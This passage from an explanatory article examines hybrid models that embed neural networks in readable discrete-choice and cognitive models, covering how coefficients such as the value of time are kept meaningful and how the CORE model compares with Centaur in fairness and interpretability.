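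The hybrid's readability depends on keeping time and cost out of the network. Suppose the true effect of cost is −2 per unit. An equation with a cost coefficient of −2 and a network that ignores cost makes the same predictions as an equation with a coefficient of −0.5 and a network that contributes the other −1.5. Both fit the data equally well, but the second equation implies a value of time four times as high.

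Sifringer and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating travellers' choices with known coefficients. When the equation and the network had separate inputs, the estimated ratio of two coefficients was wrong by 11% on average, about the same as when they fitted the true equation. When both parts received every input, the average error was 460%. The two hybrids predicted 76% and 75% of the choices correctly, so comparing their accuracy would hardly have revealed that the second hybrid's coefficients were meaningless.

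The same thing happens outside transport. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) predicts forces on the hip from motion sensors. Its network absorbed so much of the effect that the readable part showed none until the researchers corrected for this.

### What keeps the coefficients meaningful

Separate inputs are the simplest protection, but they are restrictive. If income goes only into the network, the model can't represent richer travellers paying more to save an hour, because income and cost never interact. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, also object that choosing which inputs to keep readable is subjective. Separation also works less well when the inputs of the two parts are strongly correlated. In simulations by Sifringer and colleagues, a correlation of up to 0.4 did little harm, but above 0.8 the hybrid lost its advantage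 over the ordinary model.

Han and colleagues instead use the network to set the coefficients. Their model, TasteNet, takes a person's characteristics and returns that person's coefficients for time and cost, neither of which can be positive. It might give a student −1 for time and −2 for cost, which values a minute at half a franc, and a manager −2 and −1, which values a minute at two francs. Anyone can see how much a person values time, but not why the network produced those coefficients.

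The limits matter because a network without them can imply absurd preferences. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), an ordinary network fitted to journeys in New York implied that many travellers would pay for longer trips, in extreme cases as much as $1,000 an hour.

Another remedy, which *findr* (2026) applies to credit risk, lets both parts share inputs but removes from the network's features anything that a linear combination of the readable inputs could reproduce. If the network has learned a linear effect of cost plus a curve, the linear effect moves to the readable coefficient and the curve stays in the network. This makes the coefficient unique, but it no longer captures the whole effect of cost, so anyone who used it alone to predict the effect of a price rise would leave out the curve.

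Fitting the parts in sequence also works. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, first fit an ordinary logit model and freeze its coefficients. They then get predictions from TabPFN or Mitra, large networks pretrained on many tables of data, and train a small network to turn the predictions into a correction to each option's utility. The table shows their results with TabPFN on the Swissmetro survey.

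| Model | Correct, people also in the training data | Correct, new people | Value of time, francs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 63.6% | 64.8% | 91.6 |
| TabPFN alone | 76.2% | 72.5% | 72.5 |
| Logit and TabPFN's prediction, fitted together | 76.2% | 72.6% | undefined in 9 of 10 runs |
| Logit frozen first, then corrected | 74.9% | 71.6% | 91.6 |

When the researchers fitted the logit and TabPFN's prediction together, the prediction absorbed the effect of cost, and the cost coefficient usually fell to zero. The value of time could then not be calculated, because it is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. Fitting the logit first and freezing its coefficients preserved the value of time and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

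The difference between the two accuracy columns matters for other studies of this survey. Each respondent answered nine questions, so splitting the answers at random puts the same people in the training and test data. When the models were tested on new people, the hybrid's lead over the ordinary logit fell from 11 percentage points to 7. Some of the hybrid's apparent accuracy came from having trained on other answers from the same people, much as mobility networks benefit from people's repeated trips.

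### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that their hybrid always gives the same value of time as the logit model. The proof requires TabPFN's prediction to stay fixed when a price changes, even though the price is one of TabPFN's inputs. The correction then stays fixed too, so only the logit's terms change.

If the researchers instead recalculate the prediction after a price change, the guarantee no longer holds. In the Swiss data, predicted responses to a 10% price rise became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large. For trips in London, Mitra by itself predicted that a 10% rise in the cost of driving would make more people drive. With the recalculated prediction, the hybrid made the same mistake in 8 of 10 runs.

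The hybrid's extra accuracy is therefore no evidence that it better predicts the effects of deliberate changes. The direction of each response and the value of time come from the logit model alone, and Wang and colleagues warn that the hybrid will repeat any error in the logit. Estimates of the value of time from the Swiss survey have ranged from 64 to 116 francs an hour, depending on the model and on which answers the researchers included. None of these studies compared a forecast with what people did after a real price change. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) states that the coefficients of such hybrids describe relationships in the observed data, not the effects of deliberate changes.

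Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to reward learning in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They put networks inside a readable model, give each component the most general form they can, and then test which components the model needs. For instance, a network that receives the old value and the latest reward could replace the error-correction rule. A reader would still know what information that component uses, though not how it combines it. If the network had enough training data and still predicted no better than the rule, psychologists could stop looking for a better formula with the same inputs.

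Eckstein and colleagues question the usual assumption that a few values, updated a little at a time, both summarise past rewards and drive the next choice.

### Building the whole model from psychological mechanisms

In October 2026, Centaur's lead developer and a colleague published CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding"), a model whose whole architecture comes from established ideas about memory and learning (Binz and Schulz, 2026, *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*). CORE reads the transcript of an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds, passes it through six layers of memory, and predicts the next key press. It has 452,608 weights, and Centaur has about 155,000 times as many.

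Each memory is a table of numbers, **H**, that links keys to values. A key works like a label on a drawer. At each step *t*, the model receives an input **x**, calculates a key **k** from it, and works out how far the input differs from what the memory already holds under that key:

**v**ₜ = **x**ₜ − **H**ₜ₋₁ diag(**α**ₜ) **k**ₜ

It then lets the old contents fade and stores the difference:

**H**ₜ = **H**ₜ₋₁ diag(**α**ₜ) + diag(**β**ₜ) **v**ₜ **k**ₜᵀ

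The forgetting factor **α** sets how much of the old memory is kept, and **β** is a learning rate. To retrieve information, the model calculates a query **q** and returns **H**ₜ**q**ₜ, the stored information weighted by how closely its keys match the query.

When the memory holds a single number and the key is 1, these equations reduce to the error-correction rule with forgetting. Suppose the memory holds 0.5, the input is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. Without forgetting, the new value is 0.6, as in the earlier slot-machine example. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the old value first fades to 0.45, and the new value is 0.45 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.56.

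### Was the comparison with Centaur fair?

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7.0 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201 and tested it on other sessions. It typically gave the volunteer's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 58% for a transformer of similar dimensions and 52% for Centaur. It beat the transformer in all 62 studies that supplied the data, and Centaur in 47.

Centaur was at a disadvantage. CORE had been trained on other volunteers' data from every experiment in the test. The paper reports no retraining of Centaur on the new data, so Centaur had been trained only on the experiments that were also in its older collection. The researchers had also used language models to rewrite the transcripts, so even those experiments may have differed from the versions in Centaur's training data. The result shows that a small model trained on an experiment can beat a huge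 one that may not have been trained on it, but not that CORE's architecture is better than Centaur's.

The comparison with the transformer is fairer, though the transformer took ordinary fragments of text as input instead of the speech sounds CORE used. When CORE was given text fragments too, its error rose by only 3% and remained well below the transformer's. But a larger or more carefully tuned transformer might have done better.

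Every test session came from an experiment that CORE had trained on, so the scores measure how well it predicts new people in familiar tasks. Centaur has been tested on new experiments. Leaving whole studies out of CORE's training would allow a similar test.

The researchers had CORE make its own choices in simulations of 47 experiments, then checked for 67 effects that the original studies had reported. CORE reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 concerning exploration, where Namazova and colleagues had found Centaur to be weak. It reproduced only 7 of the 12 effects in language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on experiments and lacks general knowledge.

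An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, whatever its size. These experiments were also part of the training data. A one-layer version of CORE reproduced 22 effects, so about a third of all the effects tested are easy to obtain.

### How readable is CORE?

To find out which ideas matter, Binz and Schulz removed them one at a time.

| Change to CORE | Increase in prediction error |
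|---|---|
| One layer of memory instead of six | 38% |
| No forgetting | 5% |
| Text fragments instead of speech sounds | 3% |
| Storing whole inputs instead of prediction errors | 2% |

Stacking layers contributes by far the most to CORE's accuracy. The researchers present it as the psychological principle that the mind represents information at several levels, but every deep network stacks layers, and the one-layer version has far fewer weights. Learning from prediction errors, the idea with the longest record in research on reward learning, contributes least. The experiment supports the claim that all the components help, but it is only weak evidence that psychological principles are the reason for CORE's accuracy. The researchers also acknowledge that the memory equations come partly from designs that engineers developed as alternatives to the standard transformer.

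The quantities inside CORE behave partly as their names suggest. A good learner should adjust less as evidence accumulates. In the fifth layer, the learning rate fell during a game in 89 of 128 dimensions, while chance alone would give about 64. Forgetting was faster at the boundary between two games in 94 of the 128 dimensions. The paper's charts show only the dimension with the strongest effect in each case, so the pattern looks clearer than it is.

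CORE recalculates its learning rates, forgetting factors, keys and queries for every speech sound, using tables of learned weights. Unlike the error-correction rule, it therefore has no single learning rate that a psychologist could interpret as a fact about a person. Judging by the dimensions in the paper, the tables contain about 393,000 of the model's 452,608 weights. Nobody has assigned the individual weights a meaning, and each layer's output becomes the next layer's input, so a person can't follow how a transcript leads to a key press.

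Binz and Schulz concede that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not." They describe the model as a step between classical theories and black boxes, and propose replacing its learned tables with principles that have independent support. By the definition used here, CORE is a hybrid with a readable structure, though its learned tables are opaque. A psychologist can remove forgetting from CORE and see which effects disappear, which is much harder with Centaur, but can't yet use it to explain why a particular volunteer pressed one key rather than another.
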